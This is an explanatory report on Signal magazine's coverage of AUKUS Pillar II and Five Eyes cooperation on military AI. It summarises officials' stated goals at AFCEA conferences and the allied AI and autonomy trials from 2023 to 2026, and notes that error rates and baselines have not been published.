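# Signal magazine's coverage of AUKUS Pillar II and allied cooperation on military AI

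## What are AUKUS Pillar II and the Five Eyes, and how does Signal report on them?

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. The Five Eyes is an older intelligence partnership between those three countries, Canada and New Zealand. Allied armed forces now use both partnerships to try to share artificial intelligence (AI) and the data and networks it needs.

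Signal, which also uses the name SIGNAL Media, is the magazine and news site of AFCEA International, the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association. It covers both partnerships for officers, officials and defence contractors. AFCEA also runs many of the conferences that Signal's reporters cover.

### AUKUS and its second pillar

AUKUS has two pillars. Under Pillar I, Australia is to acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced military technology. The Australian Department of Defence says Pillar II's mission is to develop and deliver "advanced capabilities" faster, with particular attention to "near-term warfighting objectives", and expects the results to help the three partners' forces operate together better.

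According to a 2023 explainer from the United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney, the list of technologies began in September 2021 with four areas: cyber, AI, quantum technologies and undersea capabilities. In April 2022 the partners added four more: hypersonics and counter-hypersonics (very fast missiles and the defences against them), electronic warfare, innovation, and information sharing. The Centre classes innovation and information sharing as functional areas and the other six as technological. Innovation here means linking the three countries' defence research bodies and bringing in commercial technology more efficiently. Information sharing means passing sensitive material between the partners faster and in greater volume.

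AI was one of Pillar II's original technology areas, and the partners later broadened that area to "AI and autonomy". Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person directing each step. The stated aims are to adopt such systems sooner, make them more resilient and defend against an enemy's use of AI. In practice, this work overlaps with other areas. An undersea drone falls under undersea warfare but needs autonomy to navigate, and a model that one country has trained may be of little use to a partner that cannot see the data behind it.

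Pillar II has had no common fund of the kind that NATO members use for some joint development. In 2023 the United States Studies Centre called its financing "opaque at best". Australia had committed A$151.6 million over four years without a breakdown. The US Department of Defense had requested US$25 million for five AUKUS projects, including US$5 million for a cloud-based hub where the three countries could develop AI together. The United Kingdom had announced no funding specific to Pillar II. According to *AUKUS announces first Pillar II signature project*, a client briefing by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the UK has since pledged £150 million to the first "signature project", a set of payloads for undersea drones that the partners announced in May 2026.

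The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) in December. The paper says Pillar II has important mechanisms for cooperation and experimentation, but that the test will be whether it delivers.

### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes grew out of wartime codebreaking. *Revealing Secrets About Deep Australia-UK-US Intelligence Connections* (Blaxland, 2024) traces Australia's part to 1942, when General Douglas MacArthur set up his headquarters in Australia and Australian and American codebreakers began working together in units with deliberately dull names, such as the Central Bureau. They worked on signals intelligence, which involves intercepting an opponent's communications and extracting information from them.

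The United States and the United Kingdom formalized their intelligence exchange in the UKUSA partnership of 1946. According to the U.S. Army's *Common Knowledge*, this had grown into the five-country arrangement a decade later. American codebreakers had found signs of Soviet spies in Australia, and Blaxland writes that to remain a member, Australia had to convince its partners that it would improve its counter-espionage. It founded a domestic security service in 1949.

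Sources give different dates for the founding of the Five Eyes. MilitarySpot's *Nations Hammer Out Foundation for Digital Transformation* (2026) states that all five countries formed the alliance on 14 August 1941. That is the date of the Atlantic Charter, a declaration by Roosevelt and Churchill alone, and it does not fit the Army's history. The article is better evidence of what the five countries do now. It describes a four-day summit at the Pentagon in May 2026, where the US defence department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, hosted her counterparts for talks on aligning their digital work. Earlier talks of this kind covered common standards, cyber resilience and machine learning. The Five Eyes countries now cooperate on defence networks as well as intelligence, and their work on networks bears most directly on military AI.

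Canada and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes but not to AUKUS. The two arrangements also have different purposes. The Five Eyes exists chiefly to share intelligence, while Pillar II exists to develop equipment and software and put them into service. Pillar II work therefore falls under US arms-export law, chiefly the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Blaxland presents AUKUS as a continuation of eighty years of trust between intelligence services, but complains in the same essay that the export rules did not reflect that trust. The United States eased those rules for Australia and the United Kingdom later in 2024.

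The Five Eyes and AUKUS are different arrangements, and a Five Eyes panel covered in Signal includes officers from Canada and New Zealand, which are not AUKUS members. When one of those officers expresses a hope about sharing data, the officer is not making a statement about Pillar II.

### Interoperability and interchangeability

Officials use two terms for the aim of this cooperation, interoperability and interchangeability. Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces and systems to exchange information and work together. Interchangeability is a stronger condition, in which one country's system, model or unit can take the place of another's.

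Suppose the Royal Navy builds a sonar package for its undersea drone. The drone and an Australian frigate are interoperable if the drone can send its sonar data to the frigate in a format the frigate's computers can read. The package is interchangeable if an Australian crew can remove it, fit it to an Australian drone and use it at sea.

Accounts of the 2026 payload project describe the same equipment as both interoperable and interchangeable. Squire Patton Boggs describes payloads that are meant to be interoperable across the three fleets. SOFX's *AUKUS signs undersea drone deal with interchangeable payloads deliveries in 2027* (2026), a defence news report that cites a British government fact sheet, says each country will first develop payloads for its own mission, and the partners will then make them interchangeable and move to joint production. Interchangeability is much more demanding.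 A shared data format might be enough for interoperability, but swapping payloads also requires matching dimensions, power supply, connectors and control software.

The gap is even wider with AI. Two countries' systems can exchange target reports while each runs its own model. But a force that puts the other country's model on its aircraft has to rely on software whose training data it may never have examined.

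### Signal and its publisher

AFCEA is a nonprofit founded in 1946. Its brochure for prospective members, *Turning Purpose Into Impact*, lists more than 30,000 individual members and more than 1,700 member companies, in about 140 chapters across more than 30 countries. Members come from the armed forces, civilian government, universities and industry. Bruce Crawford, a retired US Army lieutenant general, is president and chief executive.

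AFCEA describes Signal as its "official media" on its subscription page, *SIGNAL Media*. Signal consists of a monthly magazine, a website, newsletters, webinars, videos and a podcast. Members receive the magazine at no extra cost. In 2025, non-members paid $50 a year for the digital edition, or $80 for print within the United States.

AFCEA, Signal's publisher, promises "accurate, unbiased and ethical reporting" on the subscription page, and in the brochure it offers unbiased journalism that bridges the perspectives of government and industry. Neither the page nor the brochure supports these claims with a corrections policy, a rule on sources or an explanation of how AFCEA keeps reporters apart from the staff who sell sponsorship.

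The brochure shows AFCEA's sources of income but gives no accounts, so the share from each is unknown. AFCEA takes in money from members' dues, exhibition space, sponsorship and subscriptions, and its educational foundation accepts donations. Government and military staff register for its conferences for free, while companies are offered "brand exposure to key government buyers", which suggests that industry pays for much of the conferences. Signal is part of what AFCEA offers companies, and the brochure's page about the magazine includes a testimonial from a marketing manager at BMC Software, who was pleased with a webinar because attendees got in touch and agreed to meetings.

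Signal's publisher earns money from companies that sell to the officials Signal quotes, and its conferences need those officials to keep coming, so the magazine has little reason to embarrass them. These facts are not evidence that a sponsor has shaped an article.

### Reporting from the conference floor

Much of Signal's coverage of allied cooperation comes from AFCEA's own events. The most relevant here are WEST and TechNet Indo-Pacific. WEST is a naval conference and trade exhibition in San Diego that AFCEA hosts with the U.S. Naval Institute. TechNet Indo-Pacific, held in Honolulu, is AFCEA's conference for the region where US commanders expect to need help from Australia and other allies.

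AFCEA's *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Alliances Closer*, a Signal article on WEST 2025, is a representative example of the magazine's reporting. The reporter attended panels on 29 and 30 January, and the article consists almost entirely of what the speakers said, with a line or two of context on each. A note at the end discloses that AFCEA co-hosts WEST and that Signal is its official outlet. The 2026 equivalent, AFCEA's *Five Key Takeaways From the Five Eyes Discussion*, carries the same disclosure but includes slightly more original reporting. Canada's naval attaché, Captain Luc Tremblay, spoke to Signal directly about a forthcoming industrial strategy, and the reporter added spending figures and a quotation from a Canadian government press release.

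Reports like these are good evidence of what a named person said, when, and in what role. They can also record public disagreements between allies, which joint communiqués rarely do. At WEST 2025, Robert Thomas, a retired US vice admiral, spoke after the Royal Navy's attaché and said he would rather the British focus on NATO than sail the South China Sea. He also wanted more money for Pillar II.

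The AFCEA article does not establish whether Thomas's claims are right. He put the United Kingdom ahead of the other Five Eyes countries in AI, uncrewed platforms and hypersonics, and the article attributes this ranking to him without giving readers a way to check it. He also recalled pleading with Australian naval officers to scale back their submarine plans. The reporter cautiously wrote that he was retelling what he had "supposedly" said, but the article includes no Australian account to compare with his.

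A speaker's position also matters. Thomas had left the Navy and was lecturing at the University of California San Diego, so his views on AUKUS were his own. Serving attachés are closer to official policy, but they have their own aims when they address suppliers. Commodore Gus Carnie, the Royal Navy's attaché, asked industry at the 2026 panel to press his government for higher defence spending. He also complained about waiting 18 months for a sharing agreement, but he named neither the agreement nor the countries, so readers cannot verify the complaint from the article.

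Breaking Defense's *‘More work to be done’ to lower barriers to tech-sharing* (2025), from the same San Diego conference, reported an Australian official's view that the partners still had to cut red tape before Pillar II technology could move freely. Signal's article on the two panels does not mention this. The US Navy used the conference partly for publicity. *NAVIFOR Showcases Information Warfare Capabilities at WEST 2025* (Rodriguez, 2025), a press release from the Navy's information warfare command, described leaders and industry partners gathering to highlight the importance of information warfare.

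### The coverage from 2022 to 2026

The coverage begins with a three-part series by Signal journalist Kimberly Underwood on the deepening of US ties with Australia in technology and military affairs. AFCEA's *SIGNAL Media Wins Multiple APEX Awards for Excellence* (2023) announced in July of that year that the series had won a trade prize for writing, so it appeared by mid-2023, and probably in 2022. Reports from TechNet Indo-Pacific followed in November 2023, then from the WEST panels of January 2025, another TechNet later that year and the WEST panel of February 2026. The latest piece, SIGNAL Media's *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next ‘Failure of Imagination’* (2026), is apparently from the September issue.

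Three Signal articles, two conference indexes and a prize announcement are enough to establish those dates. Signal is a monthly magazine with a busy website, so these six pages don't show how much it has published on AUKUS.

In covering the TechNet Indo-Pacific and WEST conferences, Signal's reporters have mostly treated military AI and alliances as separate subjects. SIGNAL Media's *Technet Indo-Pacific 2023 Coverage* (2023) and *TechNet Indo-Pacific 2025 Coverage* (2025) list eight reports each, and none of the sixteen headlines contains "AUKUS" or "Five Eyes". AI appears in one headline from 2023 and three from 2025. Two of the 2023 summaries mention allies or partnership, but none of the 2025 summaries do, and that year's AI stories concern American commands. The WEST articles cover alliances but say little about AI. The 2026 report on the Five Eyes panel never mentions it, and the 2025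 one does so only in Thomas's ranking of the British. The September 2026 feature covers both subjects, discussing what AI, allied collaboration and cybersecurity could do for intelligence work.

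## What goals do officials set out in Signal's reports?

Most goals that officials set out in Signal's conference reports concern alliances in general. The officials want allied forces to coordinate where they sail, exchange information faster and do one another's jobs when necessary. The speakers say little about AI. Only one, a retired American admiral, connects it with the Five Eyes, and he was ranking the allies' technology, not proposing a joint project. The three AUKUS governments describe Pillar II more concretely, as a way to put particular equipment into service soon.

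### Australia's aims in 2022

Kimberly Underwood's prize-winning series was titled "The United States Deepens Ties with Australia Across Technology and Military Fronts". AFCEA's prize announcement does not name its three parts. They may well be the three articles on Australia that Signal published in 2022, but the only evidence is the articles' subject and date.

The earliest report is AFCEA's *Australia Adapts for the Future*, an interview-based piece on Arthur Sinodinos, then Australia's ambassador to the United States. AFCEA's *April 2022* (2022), that month's contents page, lists it under the Indo-Pacific region. Sinodinos said Australia was building its own military technology while drawing on new technology from its partners. The partnerships he described start with old treaties such as ANZUS, the Cold War pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

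Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister and defence minister, spoke to journalists at the embassy in Washington on 14 July 2022. His Labor government had inherited AUKUS from its opponents when it took office in May. According to AFCEA's *Australia Seeks Strong Technology Alliance* (2022), Marles promised to continue with it and talked mostly about submarines: which British or American design Australia would choose, how soon the first boat could be in the water, and how to cover any gap before then. He also wanted the allies' defence industries to work together in a "more seamless way".

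Other technology came second. Marles named hypersonics and electronic warfare, and he left open the possibility of pursuing them with only one of the two partners. AI does not appear in the article, which is a little surprising because it was one of the original technology areas and the partners added the other two later. But Marles was giving examples, so the omission is weak evidence about Australia's priorities.

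The third article, AFCEA's *Air Components Strengthen Ties With Australia* (2022), describes the effort to make the American and Australian air forces work as one, but does not cover AUKUS or AI. An Australian defence spokesperson told Signal that Enhanced Air Cooperation, a programme that began in 2017, aimed to let the two forces "operate together seamlessly". In the 2022 fiscal year, the programme brought American F-22 fighters and B-1 and B-2 bombers to Australian bases. Air Commodore John Haly, Australia's air attaché in Washington, wanted the integration to extend beyond flying to intelligence, planning, administration and logistics.

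General Kenneth Wilsbach, then commander of U.S. Pacific Air Forces, wanted his service to have the E-7 Wedgetail as soon as possible. The E-7 is a converted airliner with a powerful radar, from which a crew can direct a battle over a wide area. Wilsbach had flown on it, and Australia, the first country to use it, had brought several to an exercise in Alaska that August. Pillar II is supposed to help allies adopt each other's systems faster, although the E-7 is much older than AUKUS.

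### Interoperability, interchangeability and "integrated by design"

Officials differed widely on how well the allies already worked together. In the article on the air forces, a spokesperson for U.S. Pacific Air Forces called the two services "highly interoperable". Rear Admiral Brett Sonter, an Australian officer serving with the U.S. Pacific Fleet, rated the allies' interoperability five out of ten. He made the remark at TechNet Indo-Pacific on 13 April 2022, as reported in AFCEA's *Trust Is the Cornerstone to Building Indo-Pacific Alliances* (2022).

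Both judgments can be right. The spokesperson was talking about air forces that train together regularly, while Sonter was on a panel about sharing information, which requires each country to let sensitive data out of its own networks. Two air forces could fly well together and still share information poorly. For AI, information sharing matters more, since a jointly built model needs data from each partner.

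Brigadier Alan Lister, a Royal Marine who was deputy director for policy at U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, sat on the same panel. He said that interoperability is harder to achieve than interchangeability. Interchangeability is usually considered the harder of the two, but Lister used the word to mean being able to count on an ally somewhere else to do what needs doing. For example, a British frigate could patrol a strait on Australia's behalf without exchanging data with an Australian ship. The Australians would have to trust the British crew, but the two navies would need little common technology. Interoperability does need common technology, and Lister noted that the Indo-Pacific has nothing like NATO's standardization agreements.

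AFCEA's *Stronger Alliances Will Counter Evolving Threats* reports on a keynote at TechNet Indo-Pacific by Lieutenant General Laura Lenderman of the U.S. Air Force, then deputy air component commander at Indo-Pacific Command. She argued that the allies should move from interoperability to full interchangeability and be "integrated by design". By "integrated by design" she meant a lasting framework that combines the allies' capabilities from the outset. For software, that could mean agreeing on a data format before any country starts writing code, instead of building a translator between finished systems.

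The article gives no date for the keynote beyond "Wednesday." SIGNAL Media's list of reports from the 2025 conference does not include the article, so Lenderman probably spoke at an earlier conference.

Lenderman's examples were mostly about exercises and operations. She wanted to replace two-country events with larger ones, and the article cites joint exercises with Australia and the Philippines. The Philippines belongs to neither AUKUS nor the Five Eyes, so her "allies" were a much wider group. She called for rapid innovation in cyber communications and battle management. Armed forces use AI in these fields, but the report of her speech mentions neither AI nor AUKUS. It also doesn't specify whether aircraft, crews, software or whole units would have to become interchangeable.

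A panel of American and Australian officers had a narrower version of the same goal. They wanted the two countries to synchronize their technical systems and operations. AFCEA's *Seeking Synchronicity for Assured C2 in the Indo-Pacific Region* covers the last day of TechNet Indo-Pacific, held from 7 to 9 November, apparently in 2023. The panel, which included Group Captain Dan McManus of the Royal Australian Air Force, discussed how commanders could keep directing their forces when an enemy disrupts communications.

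### The dispute over priorities at WEST 2025

The sharpest disagreement in Signal's coverage is about where each ally should send its ships. AFCEA's article on WEST 2025 discusses Rear Admiral James Parkin of the Royal Navy and Vice Admiral Robert Thomas, the retired American submariner, together, but they spoke on separate panels. Parkin spoke on 29 January, on a panel about maritime security, and Thomas spoke the next day, following Commodore Roger Readwin, the British naval attaché.

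Parkin, then the Royal Navy's "director develop", argued for a British presence in the Indo-Pacific. Britain left its last permanent base there in 1971 but later decided to keep ships in the region continuously. Parkin pointed out that this commitment had survived changes of government. He said these small ships, about the size of a corvette, could reach places Britain had been unable to access for 50 years. A carrier group was due to follow within months.

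His main argument was about the value of sailing with allies. He said Britain learned how much "convening power" a carrier group has when it deployed one in 2021. That same year, the Five Eyes countries made their first joint passage through the South China Sea, to uphold the UN convention on the law of the sea. On this view, a British ship is useful partly because it helps show that five governments hold the same position on the law, which the United States could not show by sending more ships of its own.

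Citing limited budgets, Thomas compared the Five Eyes to a body with five parts and proposed that each country build on its strengths and cut other things. New Zealand would look after its own region through expeditionary operations, maritime and airspace security, and disaster relief. Canada would focus on the Arctic, and Britain on NATO. He said he gets into trouble for this proposal "all the time".

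For Australia, specialization meant giving up most of Pillar I. Thomas said he had urged Australian naval officers to "just stop at phase one" during a trip to Adelaide about two years earlier. In that phase, American and British submarines visit and operate from Australia, before Australia acquires any of its own. He told the officers that Australia should improve HMAS Stirling, its submarine base in Western Australia, then turn to other things in its national interest, and that they should learn to say no to the United States. He also suggested putting more money into Pillar II, but the article doesn't specify how much or for which technologies.

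Thomas mentioned AI when he discussed the United Kingdom. He ranked the country as the leader in new technology and concluded that it should act more as the group's thought leader. He did not describe how British work on AI would reach the other four navies. Canada and New Zealand are not members of Pillar II, so they could not get it through membership.

His plan also requires any navy that gives up a role to trust that an ally will fill it in a war. Yet in the same remarks Thomas worried about trade between the Five Eyes after 20 January, when a new American president took office. He saw strong economies and trade agreements as part of deterrence, and complained that the US defence department received ten times as much money as the State Department. If the allies are uncertain about trade with Washington, they have some reason to keep military capabilities that Thomas would have them drop.

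Rear Admiral S.M. Waddell, deputy commander of the Royal Canadian Navy, accepted part of Thomas's argument. Canada had updated its Arctic policy and would soon have six Arctic and offshore patrol vessels, and covering the northern flank would free its partners to focus elsewhere. But he would not give up the Pacific, which he called fundamental to Canada's prosperity and security. Canada's Indo-Pacific strategy and defence policy came with $70 billion over 20 years, including the means to send up to three warships to the region each year.

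Parkin and Waddell were serving officers defending what their governments had already decided, whereas Thomas spoke only for himself.

### The Five Eyes panel of 2026

A year later, serving officers at WEST took up parts of Thomas's idea in a milder form. AFCEA's article on the 2026 panel presents five takeaways. Four of the speakers were serving: Commodore Gus Carnie, the British naval attaché; Commodore David Frost, the Australian naval attaché; Captain Luc Tremblay, the Canadian naval attaché; and Timothy Gore of the Royal New Zealand Navy. The American speaker, Scott Tait, had served 27 years in the US Navy and was chief operating officer of StartupScience.IO.

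The takeaway most relevant to allied goals was coordination. Frost said the Five Eyes countries could not each keep passing through the Indo-Pacific and leaving, and that they had to align their policies and plan their presence together. Carnie added that no country needed to duplicate what another was already doing, and that each should bring its own strength. This resembles Thomas's five-part body, but nobody on the panel told an ally to leave the region. Tremblay insisted that Canada is a Pacific nation and pointed to its work with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines.

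Carnie gave the example of a British submarine that is in the region when a crisis breaks out. He said the Americans, Canadians, Australians or New Zealanders should be able to give it tasks, and it should carry them out on behalf of the countries there. Lister would have called this interchangeability. The goal is ambitious, since governments guard the command of their submarines closely, but the allies could reach it with the submarines they have because it concerns command.

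The speakers also warned about China. Tait described its actions in the South China Sea as part of a four-stage campaign. In his account, China first undermines people's confidence in their institutions, then destabilizes their country, then brings on some form of conflict, and finally restores order on its own terms. He said the campaign was now between the third and fourth stages. Carnie called Russia the "acute and immediate" threat and China the "existential" one, and said that allies should treat every Chinese fishing boat as an intelligence collector. The article offers no evidence to test the speakers' assessments.

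The other three takeaways were about money and the US Coast Guard. Tremblay expected Canada to publish its first defence industrial strategy within days, and the reporter noted that the 2025 budget proposed $6.6 billion for it over five years. Carnie welcomed American political pressure on Britain to spend more, because politicians did not listen to his own appeals. All the panellists praised the Coast Guard, and Canada was holding more exercises with it in the Arctic.

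The article mentions neither AUKUS nor AI. The panel came closest to Pillar II when Carnie complained about slow sharing agreements. This is partly because the speakers were naval attachés, who represent their services abroad and think about ships, visits and exercises, while other officials run the technology programmes.

### How these goals compare with the stated aim of Pillar II

David Nockels leads the division of the Australian Department of Defence that carries out Pillar II. He briefed companies on it in June 2026, in the department's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar*. He repeated the stated mission of faster delivery and tied it to Australia's strategy of "deterrence by denial", which means persuading an opponent that an attack would fail.

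The three defence ministers met in Singapore on 30 May and reaffirmed their commitment to AUKUS in the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*. They also announced the payload project for undersea drones. Nockels said its purposes include surveillance, strikes, hunting submarines, and protecting cables and other infrastructure on the seabed. The plan overlaps with what officers told Signal's reporters but is much more specific. Deliveries are to start in 2027, and outsiders will be able to check whether they do, whereas Lenderman and Frost set no date or measure for integration or coordinated presence.

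Nockels called "interchangeable and integrated" payloads the crux of Pillar II. His wording is close to Lenderman's, but he meant equipment that each of the three countries can fit and use, whereas Lister and Carnie meant forces that can stand in for one another. An Australian drone could carry a British payload even if the two navies could not direct each other's submarines, and the reverse is also possible. An official who reports progress on "interchangeability" may therefore mean either equipment or forces.

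The payload project also involves specialization, but of a different kind from Thomas's. Each country's first payloads will have a different type of effect, and the other two countries will be able to buy them. This spares each country the cost of developing everything itself without requiring it to give up a mission or a region, which would be far harder for a government to accept.

Thomas's wish for more Pillar II money is harder to compare with policy. Nockels said that Australia pays for all its Pillar II work through the Integrated Investment Program, its general plan for buying military equipment. He said this was deliberate, because too many innovation programmes had struggled by working in isolation, and a project inside the main plan has a military customer waiting for it. He also said that few contracts would be for Pillar II alone. This approach may well get equipment into service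 faster, but people outside government will find it hard to tell whether Pillar II spending has risen.

Some American officials have described AUKUS in terms as broad as those in Signal. In Air University's *AUKUS Shines Spotlight on Power of Partnerships, Pentagon Official Says*, a Pentagon official named Mortelmans said the partners were already developing, testing and fielding technology together under Pillar II. Her "ideal vision" was for AUKUS to become part of how the US defence department operates, which is close to "integrated by design".

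Government officials go further on AI than the speakers in Signal. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for emerging capabilities, said on 9 January 2024 that his department had spent about a year considering what AI cooperation with its closest allies should look like. C4ISRNET's *From drones to sonobuoys, AUKUS partners betting on AI* (2024) reported the remark as AUKUS was beginning to produce results in AI and autonomy. Nockels did not name AI in his statement of the mission, but his list of the past year's work included AI software that helps an aircraft's crew search for submarines and AI models that run on robotic vehicles. The officials who run Pillar II treat AI as a component of such equipment, and their goal is to have the equipment in use.

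## What have the AI and autonomy trials shown?

Since 2023 the AUKUS partners have flown drones in joint swarms, passed AI models between countries and steered each other's uncrewed vessels from across the Pacific. The trials are good evidence that the three countries can connect their systems, but much weaker evidence of how well the AI works, because the governments have published almost no measurements. Searches found no Signal reports on the trials, though the magazine may have covered them, so the evidence comes from the governments and from outlets that mostly relied on them.

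### Upavon and Cultana, 2023

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) organized the partners' first joint AI and autonomy trial, held at Upavon in Wiltshire, England, in April 2023. Drones from the partner countries coordinated as a swarm and used AI to detect and track military vehicles. Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS* (2023) reported that more than 70 people took part. The aircraft included the British Blue Bear Ghost and the Australian Insitu CT220. The ground vehicles were Challenger 2 tanks, Warrior armoured vehicles, a hired self-propelled gun and an infantry fighting vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc.

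The organizers reported as their main results that they had retrained models while the aircraft were flying and that the countries had exchanged models. A detection model learns from labelled images, so if it does not recognize a vehicle, engineers can add pictures of that vehicle, retrain the model and send the new version to the drone. Doing this during a flight would be useful in a war, since an enemy may use equipment or camouflage that nobody has photographed.

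The British defence ministry called these results "world firsts". The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* calls them firsts only "for the trilateral", meaning for the three partners working together. That claim is easier to believe, because the ministry would need to know what every other armed force had tried, including in secret, to support its own.

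The second trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE), took place in South Australia in late 2023. US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) describes unarmed British and American robotic vehicles standing in for missile launchers and other long-range weapons at the Cultana Training Area. Australian scientists tried to make the vehicles fail by attacking them with electronic warfare, interfering with their optical sensors and disrupting the signals they used for position and timing.

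The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) explains that the scientists wanted to know whether the vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected to the network. The department called the trial a success. But such trials are meant to find weaknesses, and US Indo-Pacific Command does not report which attacks worked, how many vehicles stopped or what the engineers fixed. An obvious reason to keep this secret is that a list of effective attacks would help an enemy.

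### RAAIT and the exchange of models

The Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technology (RAAIT) trials began at Upavon. The next major test was at Project Convergence, a large experiment that the US Army hosts for its own forces and allies. The defence publisher Janes reported that Dstl announced the trial on 9 August 2024.

Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems* gives the clearest account of what happened. A British RedKite drone located opposing forces with help from a plug-in for the Tactical Assault Kit, a map application. A second drone took detailed pictures to confirm the sighting. The information went to an operations centre, where a uniformed "AI officer" checked it before an Australian XT-8 drone carried out a simulated strike.

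This sequence mainly demonstrates interoperability, because an Australian drone could act on what a British drone had found. Interchangeability is more demanding, because one country's system must be able to take another's place. Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, said RAAIT had reached that stage. She said each country used to train its own models on its own data for its own vehicles, but the partners could now use "any combinations of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms".

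An invented example shows what that would involve. Suppose Australia has the data, the United States has the model and Britain has the drone.

1. Australian drones have filmed a type of armoured vehicle in dry scrub. Analysts draw a box around the vehicle in each image and label it. All three countries have to use the same labels. If the Australians write "armoured vehicle" where the Americans distinguish tanks from troop carriers, the model will learn muddled categories.
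2. American engineers take a model that already recognizes vehicles, mostly from American images, and train it further on the Australian ones. They keep some of the images back and use them to test the result.
3. The team loads the model onto the British drone. The drone may have a weaker computer, or a camera that sees the ground from a different height and in less detail, so a model that did well on the Australian images may do worse in flight.
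4. The drone searches an area and marks a suspected vehicle on a shared map, with its position and a score for how confident the model is. An officer looks at the picture and accepts or rejects the detection. Engineers can use the rejected ones to retrain the model.

The British and American models are interchangeable for a task if the British crew can replace their own model with the American one without rewriting the drone's software, and the drone still does its job. The best test would be to fly both models over the same targets and compare the results.

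According to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, a joint team retrained AI and loaded it onto the drones during the exercise, which supports part of Sablon's claim. But the government does not say which country's data or model was used on which drone. If each country supplied one dataset, one model and one type of drone, there would be 27 possible combinations, 24 of them mixing countries. The official accounts do not specify how many the RAAIT team tried.

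In the Australian Department of Defence (2024) account of the trial, Sablon also said that sharing data made the coalition stronger because it no longer trained its systems only on American operational data. This is plausible, since a model trained only on images of American deserts may well perform poorly in an Australian forest, and allies can supply images from places where US forces seldom operate.

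She told Inside Unmanned Systems that it was "a huge milestone" to collect data, train a model, test it and adapt it to an unexpected threat in under ten hours, close to the fighting. Ten hours is one of the few public performance figures. It measures how quickly the team could produce a new model, and she gave no figure for the model's accuracy.

### Jervis Bay, Shoalwater Bay and Salisbury Plain, 2024 to 2026

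The partners took their trials to sea in October 2024 with Autonomous Warrior, a three-week event in Australia that was part of Maritime Big Play, a continuing series of AUKUS naval experiments. The Royal Navy (2024) counted 30 autonomous platforms. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*, operators in the United States controlled systems near Jervis Bay, on Australia's east coast, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast.

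Autonomous Warrior was mostly a test of communications and control. US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Partners Complete Successful Tests of Autonomous and Networked Systems* (2024) lists underwater modems, cheap surface vessels and high-altitude balloons that relay signals when an enemy blocks other links. The partners also tested a network that connects different kinds of uncrewed vehicle, and the Common Control System, which lets operators control several kinds from one place. They hoped to build an AUKUS-wide version from the best parts of each country's software. Controlling a vessel from another continent is an achievement in interoperability, but a person can do it with very little AI on board.

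AI played a larger part in Talisman Sabre, an exercise in Australia in July 2025. For the first time, the partners ran jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A, an aircraft that hunts submarines. The aircraft drops sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen underwater, and the algorithms sort through the large amount of sound the sensors collect. The Australian Department of Defence says this lets the forces find and identify enemy submarines faster than human operators could alone.

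An earlier case came in December 2023, when the UK government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS* (2023) announced that British algorithms had processed data on American maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. This is one of the clearest public examples of a country using an ally's AI on its own equipment. Together, the two cases show that the partners kept working on the same problem after the first demonstration and tried the results on another country's aircraft.

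At the same exercise in 2025, the partners used RAAIT technology on air, land and sea vehicles to detect, disrupt and delay a mock amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay in Queensland. A military headquarters directed the operation, and all strikes were simulated. This was more realistic than finding parked vehicles, because a landing force moves and defenders have to respond in time. But the department does not report how long the AI delayed the landing or how the same defenders would have done without it.

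In March 2026, soldiers from the three countries tested drone swarms at the Army Warfighting Experiment on Salisbury Plain, during three weeks of almost constant rain. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026), they assigned an area to a group of drones, which divided it up, scanned it and sent back images. Operators launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. As soldiers confirmed or rejected what the drones found, engineers refined the models to spot targets better among trees.

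An Australian drone operator, Lance Corporal Kai Smith, called the software "pretty simple". Hing-Wah Kwok, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, stressed that the partners could retrain models in the field and exchange them quickly through common standards. Colonel Jake Penley, who directs the Australian Army's office for robotic systems, said that autonomous systems were "no longer experimental". He was speaking about land warfare in general, and this may be true of some armies' drones. The trial is not good evidence that it is true for AUKUS, because the event was itself called an experiment and involved six drones running simple software.

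### What the governments have not published

The public accounts of these trials give no error rates, baselines or descriptions of failed runs. The scientists involved may have reported these in published technical papers or in classified ones.

Without error rates, "successful" can describe very different results. Suppose there are 50 vehicles in a wood. One model reports 40 objects, of which 36 are vehicles, so it misses 14 vehicles and raises 4 false alarms. Another reports 120 objects, of which 48 are vehicles, so it misses only 2 but raises 72 false alarms. A press officer could truthfully write that either model detected military targets. A commander with plenty of analysts to check the reports might prefer the second model, but a commander with few missiles and a village nearby would not.

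A baseline is the result people would get without the new system, or with the old one. The claim about the P-8A comes closest to including one, since the Australian department compares the algorithms with human operators working alone. But the department gives no times, and accuracy matters as well as speed. An algorithm that identifies submarines quickly but often mistakes whales for them could waste a crew's time and sonobuoys.

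The soldiers at Salisbury Plain finished with a series of assessed missions, so there are presumably scores, but the Australian Department of Defence has not released them. The trial grew from two drones to six, which shows that the software could handle more aircraft at once, but not that the swarm found more targets per drone or made fewer mistakes.

Even without these figures, the partners have shown that a model can move from one country's engineers to another country's aircraft, and that a commander can receive data from all three countries. This is useful to know, because incompatible software or a refusal to share data could have stopped the work at the start. The demonstrations do not show that the AI is reliable enough for combat, or that it would work against an enemy trying to fool it.

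### The undersea payload project

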